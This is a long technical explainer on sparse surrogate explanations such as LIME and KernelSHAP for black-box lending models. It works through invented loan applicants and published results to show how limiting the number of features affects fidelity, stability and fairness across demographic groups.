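# Sparse surrogate explanations and unequal fidelity across groups

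## What a surrogate explanation is and what it must be faithful to

A surrogate explanation describes how a complex predictive model behaves by using a second, much simpler model built to imitate it. Such explanations are common where a model's output affects someone who may want reasons, as in lending, medicine and criminal justice. The best-known tools for making them are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) identifies as the two after-the-fact explanation methods that credit-scoring researchers study most. Both can give short explanations that mention only a few of the model's features (input variables), such as income or age. Short explanations are easier to read, but the simple model behind one may imitate the complex model well for some groups of people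 and poorly for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such differences on four datasets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, which reports one of the few experiments directly on this subject.

### A lender's black box

Consider a lender that uses a neural network to score loan applications. For each applicant the lender enters thirty features, among them income, existing debt, missed payments and time at the current address. The network combines them through layers of weighted sums and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. The lender approves the loan if the number is at least 0.50. (Real lenders may well prefer another kind of model. Benchmarks usually put ensembles of decision trees ahead of neural networks on credit data, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes, but several hundred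 trees added together are no easier to read.)

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. The lender's own staff face the problem of complexity, since they can print every weight in the network and still be unable to say why an applicant scored 0.41. An outside auditor may never see the weights. Both can work with the model's inputs and outputs. Here, "black box" means the model being explained, written B, when people use only its inputs and outputs.

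US creditors that turn down an application must give the applicant the principal reasons, or notice of the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons, but adds that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The bureau withdrew its separate guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation, but neither changed the duty to give reasons, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out. Lenders do not have to use any particular method to find the reasons. A lender whose network has thirty input features therefore has to reduce them to about four reasons,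 and a surrogate is one way to do that.

### Local and global surrogates

To build a surrogate, an analyst runs a set of loan applications through the black-box network, records the scores, and fits a simple model, written E, to predict the network's scores. The fitting does not use data on whether anyone repaid a loan.

A global surrogate imitates the black box over a whole dataset. It might be a shallow decision tree, which sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions (more than two missed payments? debt above 40% of income?) and gives everyone at the end of the same branch the same score. Or it might be an additive model, which has one curve per feature and adds up the values read from the curves. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the risk scores that the online lending company Lending Club had given loans between 2007 and 2011. They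 did not know what kind of model or which features had produced the scores. On a scale from 2 to 36, the additive model's typical error (the root of the mean squared error) was 2.60 points, compared with 3.27 for a plain linear model. This was close to the best result, 2.48, which came from a random forest that is itself too complex to read.

A local surrogate imitates the black box only near one case, the query point, which for the lender is a single application. The analyst creates many slightly altered versions of the application, scores each with the network, and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to those scores, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. In the fitted model, each additional year at the same address might add 0.035 to the score for applicants much like this one. LIME works roughly like this, and SHAP also explains one prediction at a time.

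Global and local surrogates can disagree without either being defective. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that a feature that matters across the dataset may not matter near a given case, and vice versa. A global surrogate may also, in the words of *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), smooth away distinct regimes in the black box's behaviour. For example, if the network treats self-employed applicants differently from everyone else, a shallow tree may have too few branches to show it. Ribeiro and colleagues say that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but that holds only if the surrogate matches the black box everywhere. A surrogate that matches well on average may still match badly near a particular applicant.

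### Fidelity, accuracy and two loan applicants

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs. Researchers may measure it as the share of cases in which both models lead to the same decision, or as the average squared difference between their scores. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the proportion of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate's outputs account for. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares the black box's outputs with what borrowers actually did.

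In an invented example, a lender uses a network to score loan applicants and a surrogate model to explain the decisions. The lender refuses Amara, who has lived at her current address for eight months and scores 0.41, although she would have repaid. Her surrogate explanation gives time at address as the main reason. The lender also refuses Daniel, who scores 0.35 and would have defaulted. His explanation gives high debt as the main reason. To test each explanation, an analyst changes the feature given as the main reason and runs the altered application through both models.

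| | Amara | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Surrogate's score | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Change to the application | Five years at address | Half the debt |
| Network's score after the change | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Surrogate's score after the change | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Outcome had the lender approved | Repayment | Default |

Amara's explanation is faithful because the network responds to time at address as the surrogate predicts. The decision it describes is a bad one, and the explanation is useful because a loan officer who reads it may wonder why eight months at an address should lead to the refusal of an otherwise sound application. Daniel's explanation is unfaithful because the network hardly reacts to his debt, though a loan officer would find it much more sensible than Amara's. If he pays off half the debt and applies again, the lender will refuse him again. The surrogate's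 score for his actual application differed from the network's by only 0.02, so a check at the query point alone would have missed the problem.

In an experiment resembling Amara's case, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so that the classifier in effect detected snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The test was small and the flaw was planted, but it shows why fidelity matters, because the explanations helped by reproducing the model's reliance on snow.

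A surrogate with high fidelity can also predict real outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict quantities. Some surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Tan and colleagues compared a model fitted to Lending Club's scores with one fitted to actual defaults. For 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, having a mortgage added more risk in the defaults model than in the scores model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its scoring. Someone who used the scores model to explain why people default would have underestimated the extra risk associated with having a mortgage in those years.

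### Stability and plausibility

Stability, which is separate from fidelity, is whether the explanation stays the same when the analyst repeats the procedure. LIME relies on randomly altered inputs, so two runs on one application can give different reasons. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how much this affects fidelity at 250 query points from the Adult census dataset. Drawing a fresh sample from the same neighbourhood changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases, but the average squared disagreement with the black box was 0.00642 both times. Shuffling all the features in the sample changed the top feature in 20.4% of cases and moved the disagreement only to 0.00656. Two surrogates can therefore imitate a black box about equally well and still give an applicant different main reasons. This limits how useful a fidelity score is to a lender, who has to send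 applicants the reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues show that established tests of whether an explanation is faithful can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One such test checks whether the listed features are enough to support the prediction, and another checks whether the prediction weakens without them. From here on, we use "fidelity" more narrowly to mean agreement between outputs.

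How convincing an explanation sounds, which researchers call plausibility, is a poor guide to its fidelity. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to bring a model's explanations closer to what people expect. The methods raised plausibility more consistently than fidelity, and the paper concludes that fidelity cannot be inferred from plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found language models' explanations of their own answers convincing even when the answers were wrong. Those explanations do not come from surrogates, but a loan officer reading Daniel's file could be misled in a similar way.

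### Groups, and the average that hides them

A group here means people who share an attribute such as sex or race. Neither the black box nor the surrogate needs that attribute as an input. In US lending, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) bars creditors from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where the law permits or requires it. Tan and colleagues explain that a model trained without race can still pick up race-related patterns through correlated features that usually stay in, such as income and education. Balagopalan and colleagues generally kept group membership out of training and used it afterwards to compare fidelity between groups. To make that comparison, a lender needs the group labels even if neither model uses them.

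A fidelity gap is a difference between groups in how well the surrogate imitates the black box. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of unfairness in explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of two applicants who are identical except for their group and who both get the loan, but whose explanations count debt more heavily against one of them. If the black box really works that way, the unfairness is in the black box, and a high-fidelity surrogate should reveal it. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares groups by plausibility, meaning how well explanations of a text classifier match the words that human readers marked as important. A fidelity gap can exist whether or not the black box is fair and whether or not the explanations are plausible.

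A gap in fidelity between groups can be hard to see in the average. Suppose that 90 of every 100 applicants belong to one group and 10 to another, and that the surrogate reaches the same decision as the network for 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller. Average fidelity is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%, which most people would accept as a good imitation. Among 1,000 applicants, the surrogate would get the network's decision wrong for 45 of the 900 in the larger group and 40 of the 100 in the smaller, so nearly half of the errors would affect a tenth of the applicants. If fidelity for the smaller group dropped to 50%, no better than a coin toss, the average would fall only to 90.5%.

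A surrogate's average error can understate its error on any small part of the data, as Burger found within single explanations. He fitted surrogates to a neural network around 50 query points in an artificial two-feature problem. The average squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.0536 over the full neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the query point, where the explanation is supposed to apply. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close, so they barely affected the average.

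The difference can be large for real groups. Balagopalan and colleagues report overall fidelity above 85% for all the local explanations they tested. But when they used LIME to explain a black-box neural network's predictions on a set of law-school records, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. That was the largest gap they found with LIME, and on two of the four datasets the gap was below one point. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so a lender cannot identify it just by looking for the group with the fewest applicants.

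Whoever produces the explanation chooses how long it may be. The largest number of features an explanation may use is its feature budget, k, and an explanation that uses fewer features is sparser. The lender's network uses thirty features, while a notice with four reasons has k = 4. Some applicants' scores depend heavily on the other twenty-six, and those applicants may belong mostly to one group. The question is how lowering k affects each group's fidelity.

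## How LIME and SHAP limit the number of features

Limiting an explanation to four of the thirty features requires choosing which four to use and how to treat the influence of the other twenty-six. LIME makes both choices while fitting the surrogate. SHAP as first published does not limit the number of features, and analysts have since shortened its explanations in different ways, which can give the same applicant different attribution values.

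### LIME step by step

LIME fits its local surrogate to altered copies of the application and the black box's scores for them. It makes 5,000 copies by default, according to its Python package's documentation. It weights the copies by their closeness to the original, selects at most k features, and fits a linear model using only those features. The model's coefficients are the explanation.

With the package's default settings, the software divides each numeric feature into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training data. For every copy, it draws a range for each feature separately and fills in a value from that range, so the copies are not close variations on the original application. The linear model receives only a 1 or a 0 for each feature, depending on whether the copy falls in the same range as the original. A coefficient therefore gives the change in score associated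 with being in, say, the lowest quartile for time at address rather than any other. An analyst who switches the ranges off gets slopes instead, such as 0.035 per year, but the copies still centre on the average applicant unless the analyst changes another setting.

Closeness to the original comes in only through the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues compute them with an exponential kernel, a function that shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows:

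π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

The width σ controls how fast the weight falls. The package takes the square root of this expression and sets σ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. When the inputs are ones and zeros, a copy that differs from the original in every feature gets a weight of about 0.41, however many features there are, while an identical copy gets 1. LIME's default weighting is therefore only mildly local, since an application that has nothing in common with Amara's still counts about two-fifths as much as her own.

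In the notation used here, LIME looks for the surrogate E that minimises

Σ π(z) · (B(z) − E(z))² + Ω(E)

where the sum runs over the altered copies. The first part is the weighted squared disagreement with the black box, so a low value means high fidelity near the query point. The second part, Ω, is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if at most k coefficients differ from zero and to infinity otherwise. This makes k a hard limit, and no gain in fidelity, however large, can pay for one more feature.

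### Choosing the k features

The sure way to find the best k features is to fit a model to every possible set of k features and compare the results. A computer can manage the 27,405 ways to choose four features out of thirty, but there are about 30 million ways to choose ten. For a text with hundreds of different words, there are too many sets to search. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that statisticians have worked on this problem, called best subset selection, since at least 1967. It puts the usual k for explanations at four or five, because of the limits of human attention.

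Ribeiro and colleagues used the lasso as a shortcut for choosing features in LIME. The lasso is a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients (an L1 penalty). A large enough penalty sets every coefficient to zero, and features enter the model as the penalty falls. The algorithm lowers the penalty until k features are in the model. Because the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, LIME then re-estimates them with a second regression that omits this penalty.

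The package offers two other routines. Forward selection starts with no features, tries adding each one in turn, keeps the one that most improves the fit, and repeats until it has k features. Choosing four features out of thirty this way takes 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 = 114 regressions. The "highest weights" routine fits one model to all the features and keeps the k that contribute most at the query point. By default, the package uses forward selection if k is six or less and highest weights if it is more, rather than the lasso of the 2016 paper. The default k is ten, so a user who changes no settings gets highest weights, while the lender that gives four reasons gets forward selection.

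The choice of routine can matter for people with unusual characteristics. Suppose an applicant does seasonal work, as 2% of applicants do, and this lowers her score by 0.20. She is also in the lowest quartile for time at address, which lowers her score by 0.08. Highest weights ranks seasonal work first. In forward selection, the improvement in fit from a feature is roughly its squared coefficient times p(1 − p), where p is the share of copies that match the applicant on that feature. This is 0.04 × 0.0196, or about 0.0008, for seasonal work and 0.0064 × 0.1875, or 0.0012, for time at address. Because so few copies share her seasonal work, forward selection ranks time at address first, and with a small budget it may leave out the feature that lowers her score most. The default routine differs between k = 10 and k = 4, so differences between default explanations at those two settings may partly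 reflect the change of routine.

After the selection, the package fits the final model with ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on the squared coefficients. The rejected features still vary from copy to copy, and their effect on the score ends up in the model's constant or in its errors. The package also returns the R² of the fit and the surrogate's score for the original application. That score can differ from the black box's, even if the explanation uses every feature.

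The coefficients can still be good predictions. A tutorial in LIME's source code explains how a random forest of 500 trees classified a newsgroup post as atheist rather than Christian. Two of the six words in the explanation are "Host" and "NNTP", with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. With both words deleted, the forest's probability for atheism falls from 0.57 to about 0.31, as the coefficients predict. (Both words come from the message header, so the explanation also exposes a bad reason for the classification.)

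Ribeiro and colleagues tested the selection step on models whose important features they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify any one book or DVD review, then used LIME to generate ten-word explanations. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the important words. The test was favourable because a ten-word explanation had room for every word the model used, whereas a four-feature explanation of a network that uses thirty features must leave most of them out.

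### KernelSHAP and local accuracy

SHAP assigns each feature a share of the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. It calculates these shares with Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide the proceeds of joint work. A coalition is a set of features that keep the applicant's values while the remaining features take values from a background dataset of other applications. SHAP treats the average score over those background values as the black box's output when only the coalition's features are "known".

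In an example with two features, a black box gives an average score of 0.60. The score is 0.50 when only the applicant's debt is known, 0.56 when only her time at address is known, and 0.40, her actual score, when both are known. Debt lowers the score by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.16 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, −0.13. Time at address lowers the score by 0.04 if it is added first and by 0.10 if it is added second, so its attribution is −0.07. The two attributions add up to −0.20, the difference between her score and the average score.

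With thirty features there are more than a billion coalitions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same values as the averaging, and called the method KernelSHAP. The surrogate has an additive form,

E(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

where z is 1 for a feature in the coalition and 0 for one outside it, φ₀ is the base value (the average score), the other φs are the attributions, and M is the number of features. KernelSHAP samples coalitions, runs the black box on each with the missing features filled in, and fits this model by least squares. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) accordingly classes KernelSHAP as a local linear approximation of the black box, which is what LIME is too. The weights differ. A coalition of s features gets the weight

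π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With five features, a coalition of one or four has a weight of 0.2 and a coalition of two or three has 0.067. Small coalitions thus count as much as large ones, whereas LIME's kernel gives less weight the more the copy differs from the original. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that swapping one kernel for the other significantly changes how a linear explanation shares out a black box's non-linear effects.

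For the empty coalition and the full one, the weight formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. In practice, the regression must fit these two points exactly. The base value must equal the average score, and the base value plus all the attributions must equal the black box's score for the applicant. The second condition is local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that combine local accuracy with missingness, under which an absent feature gets an attribution of zero, and consistency, under which a feature's attribution does not fall if the black box changes so that the feature contributes more. To obtain all three properties, the regression must have no complexity penalty (Ω = 0). Limiting the number of features therefore violates at least one of them if it changes the attributions.

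Local accuracy makes the surrogate's residual zero at the query point for every applicant, so Balagopalan and colleagues found no fidelity gap on any dataset when they ran SHAP with all the features. Local accuracy guarantees the sum of the attributions, but not the individual values. According to *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022), KernelSHAP gives exact SHAP values if it uses every coalition, and otherwise draws a sample that favours the coalitions with the most weight. The attributions are then estimates, although their sum is still exact. For thirty features, the default sample is 2,108 coalitions, about two in every million.

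### Three ways to shorten a SHAP explanation

One way to shorten an explanation is to limit the number of features inside the regression. According to the documentation of SHAP's Python package, KernelSHAP has a setting that selects features with the lasso and corrects for the shrinkage the lasso causes. The user can set the number of features, set the size of the L1 penalty, or have the software choose the number with a statistical criterion that balances fit against length. The default has been the top ten features since version 0.47.0, released on March 5, 2025 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). Before that, the software applied a criterion if it had sampled less than 20% of the possible coalitions and used no limit otherwise. A lender that runs KernelSHAP on thirty features with the default setting now gets at most ten nonzero attributions.

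Limiting the number of features can make the estimated attributions more accurate. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* estimated Shapley values for a decision tree that used only 3 of 100 features, and penalised regression came much closer to the true values than averaging over sampled orderings did. The other 97 features had no effect, so setting their attributions to zero was correct. If a network uses all thirty features, however, a limit of ten wrongly sets twenty attributions to zero.

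Another way to limit the number of features is truncation, which computes all the attributions but shows only the k largest. The attributions shown are the same as in the full explanation, but they no longer add up to the score. A line for "all other features" would restore the sum without naming those features, but a denial notice with four reasons has no such line.

Analysts can also preselect a subset of features and run SHAP on that subset alone. Balagopalan and colleagues produced their sparse SHAP explanations by training the explanation model on a subset of the features. If the features outside the subset always take background values, the attributions add up to the average score given the subset, which is usually not the applicant's score. If those features keep the applicant's own values, the attributions reach the applicant's score, but they start from a different base value for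 each applicant.

Truncation and preselection can give different attributions even for a single feature. In the two-feature example above, truncating the full explanation to debt alone leaves an attribution of −0.13. Preselecting debt and averaging over time at address gives −0.10, because the calculation leaves out the effect of debt once time at address is known.

### One application with five attributions

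Suppose a lender uses a black-box model with five features, each of which raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount per unit. For a linear model like this, with the features treated as independent, Lundberg and Lee calculate a feature's attribution as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. An invented applicant, Elena, scores 0.44, and the lender refuses her because the cutoff is 0.50. The table gives the full explanation of her score and three versions that use only debt and time at address.

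| | Full SHAP | Top two shown | KernelSHAP with a limit of two | Linear model refitted on past applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Debt | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Time at address | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.136 |
| Age of oldest account | −0.07 | | | |
| Missed payments | −0.04 | | | |
| Income | +0.03 | | | |
| Surrogate's score | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.464 |
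| Residual | 0 | +0.08 | 0 | +0.024 |

The full explanation reproduces the score: 0.70 − 0.10 − 0.08 − 0.07 − 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.44. Truncation to the top two gives 0.52. The residual is the surrogate's output minus the black box's, and since the base value and the two remaining attributions appear in both, they cancel:

residual = −(sum of the dropped attributions) = −(−0.07 − 0.04 + 0.03) = +0.08

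With this residual, the surrogate would approve Elena, whom the black box refuses. The dropped attributions partly offset each other, which makes the residual smaller. If her income had counted against her by 0.03 instead of for her, her score would have been 0.38 and the residual 0.14. Truncation leaves a larger residual when an applicant's smaller attributions mostly have the same sign.

KernelSHAP with a limit of two features has no residual, because the regression must still reach 0.44. The kernel treats all features alike, so if the black box is additive and the calculation includes every coalition, the least-squares solution divides the missing −0.08 equally between the two remaining features, debt and time at address. Each receives an extra −0.04. The explanation now implies that bringing Elena's debt down to the average would raise her score by 0.14, although the black box would raise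 it by 0.10. A fidelity test at the query point alone would show no error.

The last column shows how correlation between features can change an attribution. An analyst fits a linear model to the black box's scores for past applications, using only debt and time at address. Suppose that time at address and account age have a correlation of 0.8, and that the features are otherwise unrelated. In the black box, an increase of one standard deviation raises the score by 0.08 for time at address and by 0.07 for account age. Because the refitted model leaves out account age, its coefficient for time at address includes part of account age's effect and becomes 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.136. Elena is one standard deviation below average on both, so her attribution for time at address goes from −0.08 to −0.136, and time at address replaces debt as the main reason.

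Refitting brings the surrogate's score much closer to the black box's than truncation does, and puts it back on the right side of the cutoff. But it misstates the effect of time at address. If Elena's time at address rose to the average and nothing else changed, her black-box score would rise by 0.08, not the 0.136 that the refitted surrogate gives. Refitting is therefore better for predicting scores, while truncation, which reports her individual attributions correctly, is better for learning what each feature does.

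Correlation causes less trouble in LIME, even though LIME also refits after selecting features, because its default sampling draws each feature separately. Long residence and old accounts are therefore uncorrelated in the copies. However, some copies describe unrealistic people, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old account, and the black box may give odd predictions for them. The shift in the last column mainly affects global surrogates and local ones that an analyst fits to real applications.

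### Sparsity as a setting and as a result

So far sparsity has meant a setting, k, that someone chooses. An analyst can also measure sparsity in a finished explanation, and the result may differ from what k suggests. With k set to ten, one feature may still account for nearly all of the total attribution, and LIME's lasso routine may return fewer than ten features.

The simplest measure is the number of attributions whose absolute size exceeds some threshold. In Elena's full explanation, five attributions exceed 0.01 and three exceed 0.05, so the count depends on the threshold. It also depends on the units, since SHAP can express attributions as changes in probability or in log-odds.

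The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, avoids both problems. It is 0 when all the attributions are the same size and approaches 1 when one feature among many has all the attribution. It is 0.23 for Elena's full explanation and 0.62 for the truncated one, with the three dropped attributions set to zero. Entropy, by contrast, is lower for sparser explanations. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is an absolute attribution divided by the total of the absolute attributions. The full explanation has an entropy of 2.20 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five features, and the truncated one has 0.99 bits. These measures ignore the sign of an attribution and describe only how concentrated an explanation is, so a very concentrated explanation can still have low fidelity.

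If an analyst lowers k while holding everything else constant, and fidelity falls for one group, the shorter explanation caused the fall. But if explanations that happen to have a high Gini index also have low fidelity, both may result from how the black box behaves around certain applicants, and lowering k might not reduce fidelity.

The limit k is ambiguous until the analyst says what counts as a feature. Many models need a categorical variable such as occupation to be split into yes-or-no columns, one for each occupation. In the Adult census data that Balagopalan and colleagues used, this turns 9 variables into 33 columns, and in their law-school data it turns 8 into 14. A limit of ten would remove none of the 9 census variables but more than two-thirds of the 33 columns. Only one of their four datasets, the hospital records with 49 variables, has more than ten before this conversion.

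### One set of features for everybody or one for each person

LIME and KernelSHAP select features separately for each query point. With k = 4, Amara's explanation may use time at address, income and two other features, while Daniel's uses four others. Across a thousand applicants, the explanations may mention all thirty features, although each mentions at most four. Ribeiro and colleagues kept k constant within each experiment (ten words in the simulations, six when people compared two classifiers) and left it to others to vary k from case to case.

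Preselection and global surrogates that use only a few features both explain every applicant with the same set. When two explanations use the same four features, a lender can compare the applicants directly, and it can check in advance that each feature makes sense as a reason. But the set has to suit the applicants as a whole, so an applicant whose score depends on a fifth feature gets an explanation that omits it.

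Ribeiro and colleagues rank features over the whole dataset by adding up each feature's absolute coefficients across the individual explanations and taking the square root. They use this score to choose a few cases for a person to inspect, favouring those whose explanations contain important features not yet covered. If a lender used the same score to preselect four features for everybody, a feature that mattered greatly to a few applicants could be left out in favour of one that mattered slightly to many.

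Selecting features separately for each person still relies on a shared point of comparison. SHAP attributions measure how an applicant differs from a background dataset, which can be anything from the whole training set to a single reference case. If the lender compared Elena only with applicants who had the same debt as she does, her attribution for debt would be zero. If the averages for the other features stayed the same, her two main reasons would then be time at address and the age of her oldest account, even though neither her application nor the black box had changed.

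## What shorter explanations lose in fidelity and what readers gain

When a lender cuts an explanation from thirty features to four, the explanation becomes short enough for an applicant to read but agrees less closely with the black-box model. Researchers have measured this loss of fidelity more often than the gain in readability.

### Why the best fit cannot improve when k falls

Suppose an analyst finds the best linear surrogate with at most five features, meaning the one with the lowest weighted squared disagreement on the altered copies. Every surrogate with four features was also a candidate in that search, because a five-feature model may set its fifth coefficient to zero. The best four-feature model therefore cannot beat the best five-feature model. If L(k) is the lowest disagreement that any surrogate with at most k features reaches on the copies, then

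L(1) ≥ L(2) ≥ … ≥ L(30)

This holds for any black box, as long as the analyst finds the best surrogate at each k and compares the surrogates using the same copies and measure of disagreement used to fit them. Otherwise, a shorter explanation can have higher fidelity than a longer one.

LIME's shortcuts for choosing features may miss the best set, and its default method changes from forward selection to highest weights when k, the number of features in the explanation, exceeds six. Because of this switch, a shorter explanation can fit better than a longer one. For example, an applicant might have thirteen characteristics that affect her score. Seven are rare, each shared by 2% of the perturbed copies LIME makes of her, and each moves the score by 0.10. Six are common, each shared by 25% of the copies, and each moves the score by 0.04. If the effects add up and all copies count equally, each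 common characteristic contributes 0.04² × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.0003 to the variance of the scores, and each rare one contributes 0.10² × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.0002. With k = 7, highest weights picks the seven rare characteristics, which account for 43% of the variance. With k = 6, forward selection picks the six common ones, which account for 57%.

Reducing k can also improve fidelity on new cases, because a surrogate with many coefficients may fit chance patterns in a small sample. Suppose that with unlimited data the best thirty-feature surrogate would have an average squared error of 0.0070 and the best four-feature surrogate 0.0100, but the analyst has only 60 scored applications. If the features are normally distributed and the errors are unrelated to them, fitting k coefficients to m cases multiplies the expected error by 1 − k/m on those cases and by 1 + k/(m − k − 1) on new ones.

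| Expected squared error | 4 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| On the 60 applications used for fitting | 0.0093 | 0.0035 |
| On new applications, after fitting to 60 | 0.0107 | 0.0142 |
| On new applications, after fitting to 5,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0070 |

When fitted to 60 applications, the thirty-feature surrogate does far better than the short one on those applications but worse on new applicants. With 5,000 cases, the number of copies LIME makes by default, the longer surrogate also does better on new cases. Overfitting is therefore mainly a danger when an analyst fits a surrogate to a small number of real people.

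### An explanation that must match the prediction

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study linear surrogates that have at most k nonzero coefficients and exactly match the black box's output at the query point. They call this exact match, also known as local accuracy, anchoring. In their example, a borrower gets an interest rate of 8%, and a two-feature explanation assigns −3 percentage points to her low debt ratio and +11 to her short credit history.

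A reader might infer from this explanation that other people with a low debt ratio and a short credit history get about the same rate. Koriche and colleagues measure how badly that inference fails and call the result the relevance error, R. They compare it with the fidelity error, F. If x is the query point and z a case near it,

R = average of ¼(B(z) − B(x))² over the nearby cases where E(z) = E(x)

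F = average of ¼(E(z) − B(z))² over all nearby cases

The outputs run from −1 to +1, so the factor of ¼ makes a wrong yes-or-no prediction count as 1. If an explanation for an approved applicant lists high income and low debt, and the black box rejects 2% of the nearby applicants who have both, the relevance error is 0.02.

A relevance error of zero means the black box gives the same output in every matching case. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compared SHAP explanations of security alerts on mobile networks with explanations that have this kind of guarantee. The guaranteed explanations were consistently sparser. But generating them requires access to the internal structure of a tree ensemble, which an outside auditor of a black box does not have.

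Finding the k features with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks, because it combines a search over sets of features with a count over an enormous number of cases. Fidelity error is much easier to estimate by sampling. Koriche and colleagues prove that a low fidelity error guarantees a low relevance error for any explanation that meets both requirements:

R ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F

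All features are converted to yes-or-no columns, and σ sets how much the nearby cases differ from the query point. Each column keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so at σ = 1 about 27% of the values change.

The proof uses anchoring, which makes the surrogate's output in every matching case equal the black box's output at the query point. The loss in R is then the same as the loss in F for those cases. R is their contribution to F divided by their share of the neighbourhood, and that contribution cannot exceed F. The share is at least the probability that all k listed columns keep their values, which is (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

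At σ = 1, the factor is 4.8 for five features and 23 for ten, so a ten-feature explanation needs a fidelity error about one-fifth as large as a five-feature one for the same guarantee. Adding features improves the best available fit but loosens the bound. A low relevance error also doesn't guarantee a good fit, because the explanation can still fit badly wherever the listed features change.

Koriche and colleagues tested the idea on 16 public tabular datasets. They trained a neural network on each dataset and explained ten predictions from each network (160 in total), with k = 5 (including the surrogate's constant), σ = 1 and 5,000 sampled cases. An exact solver searched for the best anchored explanation for up to two minutes, and a much faster approximate method gave nearly the same results. They also tested LIME and MAPLE, which fits a linear model to cases that a random forest treats as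 similar and has no limit on the number of features. To show how low the error could go without the limit of five, they included another anchored surrogate that could use many features.

| Dataset | Yes-or-no columns | F, many features | F, exact solver (k = 5) | F, LIME (k = 5) | R, exact solver | R, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Charges | 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
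| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.090 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 20 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| California Housing | 32 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Adult | 42 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.124 | 0.224 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |

The loss of fidelity from limiting explanations to five features varies widely between datasets. On Medical Charges, the error is the same to three decimal places with or without the limit. On Nomao, a dataset about matching records of places, the limit nearly doubles the error. For a black box that answers only −1 or +1, a surrogate that always returned 0 would have a fidelity error of 0.25, so the five-feature explanations on Nomao are only slightly better than no explanation. Explanations without the limit can also fit poorly. MAPLE's error on Adult was 0.269, worse than always returning 0.

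LIME often has a lower fidelity error than the exact solver. Unlike the solver, it does not have to match the black box at the query point, so it has more freedom to fit the cases around it. LIME failed to match the black box at that point in all 160 cases, and the average gap ranged from 0.026 on Medical Charges to 0.783 on Nomao. LIME's relative advantage in fidelity rose with the size of the gap (r = 0.92).

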